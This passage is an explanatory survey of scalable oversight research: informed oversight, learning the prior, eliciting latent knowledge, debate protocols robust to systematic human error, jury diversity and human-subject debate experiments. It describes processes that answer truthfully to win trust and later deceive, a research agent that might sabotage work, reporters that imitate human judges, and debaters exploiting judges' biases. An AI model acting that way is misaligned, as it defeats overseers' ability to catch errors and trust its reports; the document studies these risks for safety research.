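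Once the overseer has a candidate set of labels, it can explain the program's record in two ways. One is that the labelled table happens to be consistent with known facts about the world and also happens to yield good forecasts. The other is that real situations tend to resemble the table with the largest determinant, in which case the other entries are probably about right too. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner would prefer the second explanation because it accounts for both observations with one claim. But if the correct labels are complicated enough, the first explanation may still be simpler, and the overseer will then trust the forecast and learn nothing from the rest of the table. Christiano calls this reasoning speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian inference that covers the case.

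### A machine that designs a reasoner

People sometimes trust a program with almost no track record because of how it works. For example, someone who writes an automated mathematician and has a separate program check its proofs expects it to be right. An AI system might likewise think of a new way to reason and adopt it with little or no testing, which would leave the overseer without a track record to learn from.

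Christiano thinks the overseer can understand a new reasoner by first understanding its designer. If the overseer already knows everything the designer knows, it also knows why the designer expects the reasoner to work, and it can use that knowledge when it studies the reasoner. The overseer must be able to repeat this procedure from each new starting point, and if it misunderstands one designer in a long series, it will approach all the later ones with a mistaken view. The designer's reasons may also be missing from the finished reasoner. In *nuances with ascription universality*, his post about plans that training leaves behind in a network, Hubinger suggests that any definition should ascribe beliefs to a system partly by looking at the beliefs of whatever helped to create it.

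Christiano was tentatively optimistic about machines that design machines. He worried much more about opaque computations that simply work.

### Overseers who know less than the system they judge

Christiano's informed oversight problem is how to judge a system that knows things its overseer doesn't. For example, a system trained to paint original pictures may copy a work it saw in training, and the overseer can't tell this from the painting. If the system looked the work up in a file, the overseer can check which file it opened, but if the work is stored in the network's weights, the overseer may have nothing to check. The same problem can happen in computer security, where an overseer might see every bit that crosses an interface and not know which ones will cause trouble.

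Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it didn't understand, and wait for amplification to improve its understanding. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Forbidding them limits what the system can do, and by the time the overseer understands them, a more capable system will have found other actions that work for more obscure reasons. Every action also has some consequences that nobody understands, so it is unclear which actions such a rule would allow.

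Dai suspected that the overseer's main handicap was memory, because the system retains lessons from all its past training examples, while the overseer judges each action afresh. Giving the overseer the training data would help, but it is far from obvious how to guarantee that the overseer would learn everything the system learned from it.

The overseer does not have to understand every detail of how a system works. Christiano thinks that linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, so the user can rely on it because it works. The overseer has more to do when a successful method also implies things that nobody can check. Christiano gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Someone who found that Ramanujan's intuitions were right whenever a proof settled the question might reasonably trust his intuitions about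 unproved statements too.

That inference fails when a process tells the truth to win trust it can later exploit. Suppose the overseer gives a 99% probability to "this process is always right" and 1% to "this process is right only when I can check". Both hypotheses predict correct answers on every question the overseer checks, so a thousand correct answers leave the probabilities at 99% and 1%. Dai worried that the probability of the dangerous hypothesis might start near 50% and stay there, and that an iterated scheme would have to take that risk many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also replied that a process reliable only on checked questions is probably not catastrophic unless it is actively trying to push the system off course.

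Strategic systems are therefore harder to oversee than merely opaque ones. The stock-market program may go wrong on a new question, but its mistakes serve no purpose, and many will be harmless or easy to notice. A strategic process can save its false answers for occasions when they will do the most damage and nobody is checking. Its past answers contain no sign of this, so the overseer has to look inside the process to find out what it is trying to do.

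### Searching for knowledge in a form people can use

Developers could search from the start for knowledge that people can read, instead of training an opaque system and then decoding it. Christiano called this "learning the prior", where a prior is what someone finds plausible before seeing the evidence. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on their work together at OpenAI.

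Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The developers want to label a second set, in which some huskies stand on grass. A neural network might learn that a husky is a large fluffy dog like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the first set perfectly. Even people who have never heard of huskies would find the rule about the dog much more plausible.

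The scheme uses that preference. Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling dogs. The developers search for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z, and P(y | x, z) is how likely a person following them thinks it is that photograph x has its known label y. The sum covers all labelled photographs. If both rules explain the labels equally well and people find the rule about the dog 1,000 times more plausible, that rule scores higher. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them. This leaves people, rather than the model, to extend the lesson from snow to grass. Asking people for every probability would take too long, so other models learn from pairwise comparisons to predict their judgements.

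In Barnes's scheme, the instructions produce the prediction. This goes further than rewarding a system for accurate predictions and penalising explanations that sound suspicious, which would allow an explanation unrelated to how the system made its prediction.

It is hard to choose a form for z. Written instructions that captured everything a vision model has learned would be enormously long, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests that amplification or debate could help a person use a very long text. She also considers making z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could use such a network to label photographs, because it would detect the visual features for them. But the notes might be false. If someone labelled the snow detector as the husky detector, the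 network would fit the first set of photographs just as well. Barnes hopes people would reject this label after noticing that ears, tail and coat made no difference to the result, but they might not know what should make a difference in a network that predicts how proteins fold.

Barnes calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm because too much of it is unsettled. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later assessment, agrees that Christiano described the main ideas only at a very high level and left many details to work out.

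### The translator and the simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) assume that the opaque system already exists and look for a way to make it report the information it holds. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake may look as good as one that stops the thief, but the predictor could hardly predict the video correctly without somehow representing the swap.

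The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that could come out of this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
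- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

We can't tell the direct translator from the human simulator by their training scores, as with the two agents in Friedl and colleagues' proof. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats them. When a thief swaps the diamond, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. In effect, the human simulator is a bad bridging hypothesis that fits all the known facts. It links the video to human concepts and leaves out the rest of the information in the predictor.

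Better training data might separate the two. A trusted person could tamper with the camera and label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The trusted person exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the observer would give the wrong answer and lose points. But a reporter that imitated someone who checks all hundred would pass, and it would still miss an attack that relied on transistor behaviour no person knows about.

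AI assistants trained by amplification or debate could teach people about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants work exactly as intended, and object only to the amount of computation required. The predictor gained its knowledge by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. Reaching the same knowledge through steps that people understand may take far more computation, just as a network that predicts how a protein folds may need much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. A developer who can use only a little more computation than the predictor took may have to stop while people still know less than it does. The reporter can then imitate the best-informed person that this amount of computation can produce. This objection applies to the practical form of the idealised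 overseer even if obfuscated arguments and every other known problem with debate are solved.

Imitative generalisation might find the missing knowledge within the budget, but the best available model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code they use to simulate our universe. People might eventually find themselves in the code and immediately recognise the match. But nobody has described a procedure for recognising the right match in every possible case, and without one the developers again can't tell the reporter they want from a human simulator.

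Developers could also try to favour the direct translator through constraints on the reporter, such as a penalty for complexity. That fails if the predictor represents the vault as billions of particles, because finding the diamond among them may be more complicated than imitating a person. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training strategies that survived all its known counterexamples, and said it suspected that better data alone would not be enough. One entry, described in its *ELK prize results*, would reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. If two situations produce identical videos and the diamond is missing in only one, a human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter that varied its answers at random would also give different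 answers, so a difference is not enough to show honesty.

These are worst-case arguments. The Alignment Research Center counts a strategy as broken if it can describe one consistent situation in which the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. It accepts that such situations may never arise in practice, and experiments would be needed to find out how often they do.

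### Tests on real models and the position in 2026

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. They then fitted linear probes to the models' internal activations. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, and they worked best in the middle layers.

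This is encouraging for an overseer who can look inside a system, and it fits Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy, which uses probes to decide what counts as a system's reasons. It is weaker evidence about the alien cases, because Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers and could check whether a probe had found them, and because people already had words for the hidden facts. Somebody would have to guess what the rows of the unlabelled stock-market table meant before building a probe for it.

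Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent, which supports the Alignment Research Center's suspicion about better data. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, and they now generally report that this helps them catch misbehaviour but does not reliably reveal everything that shaped an answer.

The problem has also become more pressing as AI agents take on alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that their work will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that people make, or defend a proposal with arguments that people can't evaluate. Because many agents share weights and training data, having several of them check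 a result may add less than having several people check it.

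## Errors in the human judgements at the base

People share blind spots, much as AI agents with the same training do. HCH and debate both reach large conclusions by combining many small human answers. If most people get one of those answers wrong, asking more people won't correct it.

### When asking again makes things worse

Suppose the engineer reviewing the computer design makes random errors, giving the wrong answer about a block of circuitry one time in five, for an unrelated reason each time. If three such engineers inspect the block separately, their majority answer is wrong about 10% of the time. With eleven engineers, it is wrong about 1% of the time.

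Now suppose the block contains a trick that four in five engineers overlook. This is systematic error, a mistake that repeats in the same direction. A majority vote among three engineers is now wrong about 90% of the time, and among eleven about 99%, so extra answers make the developers more confident of the wrong conclusion. Doubly-efficient debate settles a disputed step by collecting many human answers, which removes random error but not shared mistakes.

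*Cognitive Science*, a set of research questions for psychologists and others from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists several causes of systematic error, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. An odd belief that only one engineer holds may do little harm in a group, because the others outvote that engineer. But in HCH every member is a copy of the same engineer, so all of that engineer's stable quirks become systematic errors.

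Debaters also have a reason to look for these errors, because exploiting one can win a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a 2026 paper, finds that a debater can shift verdicts in its favour with a move designed to trigger a cognitive bias. It suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Such checklists can make judges' verdicts more alike, but the judges may still share a bias.

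### Where the safety case depends on people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The developers train the agent through debate and look for evidence that the debaters have explored enough strategies to learn, for example, that pointing out a flaw wins more often than keeping quiet about it. They infer from good play that the agent is mostly honest. They continue training after deployment to keep it honest, and they use it only where occasional mistakes do little harm.

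Debate rewards agreement with people's judgements, right or wrong, so the inference from good play to honesty depends on those judgements being right. If nearly everyone overlooks a certain kind of backdoor in a circuit, even when shown the block that contains it, an agent that calls the circuit safe may be playing perfectly. Exploring more strategies wouldn't help, because a debater gains nothing by pointing to a flaw that the judge won't recognise. Because training continues after deployment, the developers also need good answers to questions that nobody has asked before.

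Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, took up this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post for UK AISI. He notes that the safety case sketch and the research agenda of the AI company Anthropic both identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

Irving writes M(H) for the result of a computation M that consults the human oracle H. Debate is safe only if M(H) would be safe. M can reduce random error by repeating a question, but to avoid systematic error it has to reach its conclusion through other questions that people answer correctly. Irving calls this "a lot to ask of M". He thinks developers are more likely to have a simpler computation that would be safe only if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. They would then have to strengthen the computation or change the rules of the debate, and both would require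 an assumption about how often people are wrong.

### Showing the person very little

One remedy from work on amplification is low-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer sees only about ten words at a time. The limit applies to replies from other copies of the overseer as well as to the original question, and copies must pass along anything larger without reading it.

The limit is meant to keep out inputs that would corrupt an overseer, such as blackmail. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains that an attacker might supply such an input, or a copy might come across one by chance, which becomes more likely as the number of copies grows.

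People can look for such failures in advance if the set of possible inputs is small. If checking each input took a minute, a thousand people working full time would need about ten months to check a set of 10⁸ inputs, which Christiano thought was probably safe. A set of 10³⁰ inputs, which he thought was probably unsafe, would take 10²² times as long. During the check, people could also correct ordinary mistakes in the overseer's answers if somebody knew the right answers, but they would miss a mistake that everyone makes about a ten-word question.

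The restriction discards knowledge that people can use but can't put into rules. For example, someone who sees a whole sentence can translate it better than someone who sees a few words at a time. Christiano accepts this loss and suggests that the overseer could learn to use outside translators safely. But the overseer would then have to decide when to trust a translator, still without seeing the whole sentence.

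People would also have to work out in advance how to reason in small pieces, and a division that looks harmless can change the task. Suppose the overseer splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?". The system now optimises for an approximate model of the user's values, and if that model is wrong, the system may pursue the wrong goal instead of accepting correction. A person who saw the whole request might have asked the user what they wanted.

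Low-bandwidth oversight therefore reduces the errors caused by what a person sees, but it adds others by hiding information from them. It also makes the overseer harder to assess, which is why Christiano had to consider an overseer with a limited view. He regards low-bandwidth oversight as the most likely way to keep the overseer secure. He also thinks it may be possible to leave the overseer's view unrestricted and instead train the final system to behave well in the worst case, even if some inputs could corrupt the overseer.

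### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Irving's proposal doesn't restrict what people see. It assumes that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones:

Pr[H is wrong about x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Here the distribution μ specifies how often each possible question comes up. In the debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. Whenever people are asked one of these questions during the debate, he may replace their answer with any answer he likes. The judge accepts Alice's claim only if Bob fails to refute it.

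Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions about computer designs, all equally common, and ε is 1%. People may then be wrong on up to 100 questions, and Bob may overwrite up to 100 answers. If Alice claims that a compromised design is safe, her argument may work only because people answer some questions wrongly. Bob can overwrite those answers with the correct ones, so the debate proceeds as if people had made no mistakes. If the original rules work with error-free answers, Alice then loses. This holds wherever the mistakes are, as long as Bob can find them.

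Bob can also overwrite correct answers. If Alice defends a true claim with an argument that needs all 40 of its answers to be right, he can win by changing one. Suppose instead that her argument needs only a majority of 300 separate tests, all of them favourable, and that Bob can reverse at most 100. He then loses by 200 to 100. With 180 tests, he would win by 100 to 80.

Irving says that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The judge will therefore reject some true claims. As in prover-estimator debate, these often include the claim that every part of a computer is free of backdoors.

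### When a debate seeks out the bad questions

Irving points out that his proposal is misleading until somebody specifies μ, the distribution of questions. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the one that debate produces once the debaters have learned to play well. The two distributions can be very different. For example, people may be right about 99% of ordinary questions, while the debaters steer towards the remaining 1%.

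Suppose 60% of the questions that reach people in debates come from the 100 that people get wrong. If the developers measure Bob's limit against natural questions, he may overwrite all 100. He can correct every human mistake, but he also controls 60% of the answers in the debate, so hardly any true claim could survive. If they measure the limit against the debate's own questions, he may overwrite 1% of them. Out of 10,000 questions asked in debates, people would answer 6,000 wrongly and Bob could correct only 100. False claims could win easily, so the guarantee would be worthless.

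Developers can watch the trained debaters to learn which questions debates produce, but they may not know the natural distribution of questions. In either case, they still have to assume the limit on human error. Evidence that engineers review ordinary designs well is only weak evidence that they can review designs a machine has chosen because engineers find them confusing.

Irving has suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from natural ones. Such a system would be safer, but if people mostly need help with unusual questions, it would often decline to answer and might not compete with less safe systems. He has also suggested formalising parts of a subject. People would use familiar questions to check a specification, such as a piece of code or a proof, and the debate could then rely on it in place of some human answers.

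### A snapshot of Bob

The proposal has another practical difficulty, because Bob's choice is a rule that says yes or no for every possible question. Written out in full, it would be far too long for a debate. Irving borrows an idea from cross-examination and uses a saved copy of Bob to represent the rule:

1. The debate starts with a question, and the developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
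2. Whenever they need to know whether Bob may overwrite an answer, they ask Cliff. They then restore him to his saved state, so that he remembers nothing of earlier queries.
3. Before the debate continues, they ask Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ to make sure that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual, and Bob may change an answer only if Cliff rejects it.

Since Cliff always starts from the same state, Bob can't change his mind halfway through about which answers are unreliable. Both debaters can also take into account what Cliff will do. The sample shows whether Cliff keeps to the limit. In a sample of 3,000 questions, he would reject about 30 if his rejection rate were 1% and about 60 if it were 2%.

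The sample is useful only if the developers know μ and can draw questions from it. Cliff also has to work out a great deal before the debate has shown which answers matter. Irving thought it might help to build Cliff up as the debate proceeds, but he didn't know how. Different branches of an argument may depend on the same human answer, so developers can't just give each branch its own share of the 1%.

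The result about robust arguments also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With ordinary limits, the protocol can protect only against sets of errors that have an efficient description. Cliff might be able to use a description as simple as "people overlook timing attacks", but perhaps not a list of a thousand unrelated mistakes. Irving suspected that something meaningful would still be true in this case, but he wasn't confident.

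### How to choose ε

Wei Dai raised two objections. He first asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but measuring an error rate requires comparing people's answers with the right ones, and nobody has the right answers to many of the questions people would answer in a debate.

Dai's second objection used an analogy with the halting problem. No program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an oracle could, and Alice and Bob were debating whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers would be relevant to that program, so Bob could overwrite all of them without exceeding his limit. Alice would then lose unless she could settle the question without the oracle. Dai took this as a pessimistic sign, though he wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was.

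The same thing could happen with the computer. If only 60 of the 10,000 questions concern this design, Bob can overwrite all 60 and still have 40 changes left. Dai's argument depends on Bob choosing his changes after he learns the debate's topic, as he does in the snapshot protocol. Developers could require him to choose earlier, since people's mistakes would be the same either way. But Cliff would then need to know where people go wrong on every subject, which is hard enough to know for one.

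The first of Irving's two replies about setting ε was to put more resources into some of the answers. A team of experts with plenty of time could re-examine a sample of questions from μ, and the developers could count how often the experts corrected the original answers. Corrections to 5 out of 500 answers would suggest an error rate of about 1%, plus any mistakes that the experts shared with the people they were checking. This method would find errors due to haste or ignorance but miss the most stubborn systematic errors.

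His second reply was that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. It gives them as much protection as they can get while keeping the system useful, which may be less than they need. If people are wrong about 3% of questions and the system stops being useful when ε reaches 2%, Bob can correct at most two-thirds of the mistakes.

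### Juries with different blind spots

Developers could also choose judges who make different mistakes. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine this idea in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), where judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors. The theory shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk, as Carro, Mester and colleagues explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The theory also predicts that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

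The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. When their errors are correlated, n judges are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, where γ is the correlation between two judges' errors. As *Odds Law* (2026) explains, this number can never exceed 1/γ. If γ is 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten. For panels of different AI models, *RoPoLL* (2026) takes γ to be between 0.3 and 0.5, so even a very large panel would be worth only two or three independent judges. Weak judges can also outvote a good one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single AI judge did better than the whole panel.

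The formula measures how much a jury's average varies, not whether that average is right. When a trick fools four engineers in five, a jury of ten independent engineers will still probably reach the wrong verdict. A diverse jury helps when the trick fools only a minority of its members. A hardware specialist, a programmer and a security auditor may all have blind spots, but a debater has to find a trick that works on at least two of them.

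Suppose a debater could try 10,000 tricks, and each judge would independently fall for 5% of them. About 500 would fool a single judge, about 70 would fool a majority of three, and about two would fool a majority of seven. If the debater chose a trick at random, the jury of seven would almost always be right. But a debater who can search through all 10,000 may find one of the two. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore argue that a jury must not only do well on average but also withstand the worst claims a debater could find.

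They leave open how to use jurors' stated confidence, how to make a jury diverse, whether its members should talk to one another, and whether people and AI systems should serve together. Carro and colleagues have begun to study these questions experimentally.

UK AISI asks cognitive scientists some of the same questions. Giving more weight to confident judges would help if they are also more accurate, but people can be very sure of a mistake they all share. UK AISI also asks whether raters should spend more time on each answer, which would leave fewer answers for training. The best policy may be to decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly. It also asks how people use help from AI systems, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice uncritically, and may judge an expert's trustworthiness partly by tone.

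Some of these studies could test assumptions in the theory. UK AISI wants researchers to make small changes to the inputs in a debate with human participants and see whether the outcome changes. This would show whether real arguments have the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. UK AISI also wants to study auditors who see a long stream of harmless work and have to notice a rare act of sabotage. People find it hard to stay attentive during such work, so their error rate may be highest on the few cases that matter most.

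### Whose judgement to use

For technical questions, developers can choose the base human by testing candidates on similar questions with known answers. Debate can also use different judges for different questions, such as a statistician for a drug trial and a hardware engineer for a circuit. HCH in its pure form can't do this because it copies one person, which is a reason to copy a varied group instead.

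Known answers are less help when competent people disagree about what matters. In its questions for cognitive scientists, UK AISI assumes that a machine's output has a quality that people could in theory know, even if they can't see it at once. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and plural, contested values. Developers should try to correct a bias, but a difference in values may not be a mistake.

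The human-oracle model represents disagreement between people in the same way as one person's uncertainty, because H returns a range of answers with probabilities. Suppose 20% of the manufacturer's engineers and 80% of its customers' security staff call the remote-repair port a backdoor. If security staff make up 40% of the pool and engineers the rest, 44% of the pool calls it a backdoor. If security staff make up 60%, the share rises to 56%. The majority verdict changes even though nobody has misread the circuit or changed their mind.

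Developers can reduce such disagreements by dividing the question. A competent engineer can judge who can use the port and what it lets them do, and everyone may agree on that part. The customers who would bear the risk are better placed to judge whether it is worth taking. If they still disagree, the system could report the split instead of a majority verdict.

The ε protocol can't settle this disagreement either. If the developers counted every minority answer as an error, a few disputes like this one would push the error rate above a 1% limit. If they left contested questions out of the count, they would need some other way to answer them.

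## What experiments measure the overseer against

The idealised overseer, an engineer with unlimited time and complete information, exists only as a definition, so researchers can't consult it. To test whether debate or AI assistance improves a real judge, they compare the judge's answers with an answer key that they or a panel of experts have worked out independently. If judges agree with the key more often after getting help, the researchers conclude that the help made the judges more accurate.

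### Sandwiching

Researchers call the usual design sandwiching. They choose a subject in which an AI system knows more than ordinary people and less than experts. Non-experts answer questions with the system's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. They also describe a 2022 test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone.

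A company could test its engineers in the same way. Suppose it plants backdoors in 100 of 200 computer designs and gives all 200 to junior engineers. They classify 60% of the designs correctly on their own, and 80% after two AI systems have debated each one. The company can calculate both scores because it knows which designs it put backdoors in.

The judges must not see the answer key. Anyone who knew which designs had backdoors would get every one right without the debate. Answers that are easy to look up cause the same problem, so Recchia and colleagues wrote or reworded some of their questions to stop participants finding the answers with a simple search. They also had experts verify the answers. When researchers use debate to train a model, they must also keep the key out of the rewards and use it only to measure what the training achieved, because developers won't have a key for the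 work they eventually want the model to do.

### Debate and consultancy

Early experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. This resembles ordinary human feedback, where the only case for an answer comes from the system that produced it. As Carro and colleagues recount, Alicia Parrish's team found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when Julian Michael's team let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. With the same setup, Akbir Khan's team found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But when Zachary Kenton's team studied tasks with no hidden text that year, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Some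 of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported new experiments with no hidden text, in which they collected 507 human judgements. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants recruited online picked a statement and rated their confidence, then read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it, and the participant could ask the copy questions.

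About half the participants started, by design, with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy towards them. This let the experimenters count the people a debate misled as well as those it corrected.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
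| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the procedure made no difference, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Carro and colleagues adjusted theirs for the number of tests they ran.

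Debate significantly improved judges' answers when they were asked the same question again. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Consultancy did not help, but people in that group were already right more often before they heard any arguments. The two groups ended nine points apart, which could easily be chance with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. The evidence that debate helps people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy.

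Carro and colleagues also argue that the benefit carries over to related questions. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners existed should be better able to answer a question about a supersonic crash in 2000. Judges got 58.4% of such questions right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Their accuracy was close to that of people who answered the original question again, but the comparison was too imprecise to show that the benefit carried over, since the true difference could plausibly have been as much as 13 points in one direction or 15 in the other.

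Weighted voting gave the highest score, with 65.3% of group decisions correct. Carro and colleagues calculated this figure by combining answers they had already collected, so it does not independently confirm that debate works. It does suggest that confidence is informative. Of the judges who read a debate and then answered the same question, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked with one another.

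The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts in each subject verify them, so any mistakes became part of the answer key. They also assigned each debater a statement to defend. A debater free to search for claims that people tend to misjudge might have misled people more, and Voudouris, Witte and Akata worry about this kind of search.

### When people trust the help too much

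Google DeepMind's strategy describes an ideal overseer who understands all of an AI system's reasons. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when ordinary raters see some of those reasons. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

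On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker agreed with the key 87.7% of the time, and individual raters without help did so 75.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore concentrated on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It got only 60.5% of these right, which left room for people to do better. In the main comparison, raters without help got 69.3% right. Those who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right, a small but significant improvement. None of the other displays produced a significant gain.

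To find out why, Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw everything, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, were right 84% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. Showing raters only the quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

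One group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict, as in a one-turn debate. This avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. The text was twice as long as the next longest display, and the raters may have ignored it. The model also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise using the majority verdict of people who saw its quotations. This combination was 91.3% accurate, better than either people or the fact-checker alone. However, they chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so accuracy may be lower on new sentences.

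In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and had improved to 82.7% accuracy without help on the full set. On the low-confidence sentences, showing them quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Seeing more of the machine's reasons can therefore worsen the judgement of a real person with a few minutes per sentence. An overseer with unlimited time to reflect might not have this problem, but nobody can test this.

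Recchia and colleagues found a similar tendency to follow the machine's answer. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the language model helping them was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave.

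Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other half's.

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online, or about 1,700 hours in all. Everyone saw an AI's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that might help them check its answers. The people with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

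Recchia and colleagues designed the first of these studies after re-examining the data behind Bowman's encouraging 2022 result. They suggest that Bowman's participants may have answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Combining people's knowledge with the model's in this way can beat either alone without anyone detecting the model's mistakes, and the advantage shrinks as the model learns what the people know. In the version published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested.

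### AI systems as judges

Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers are likely to use an AI judge for most of them. Researchers often choose a weaker model as the judge to imitate a person overseeing a more capable system.

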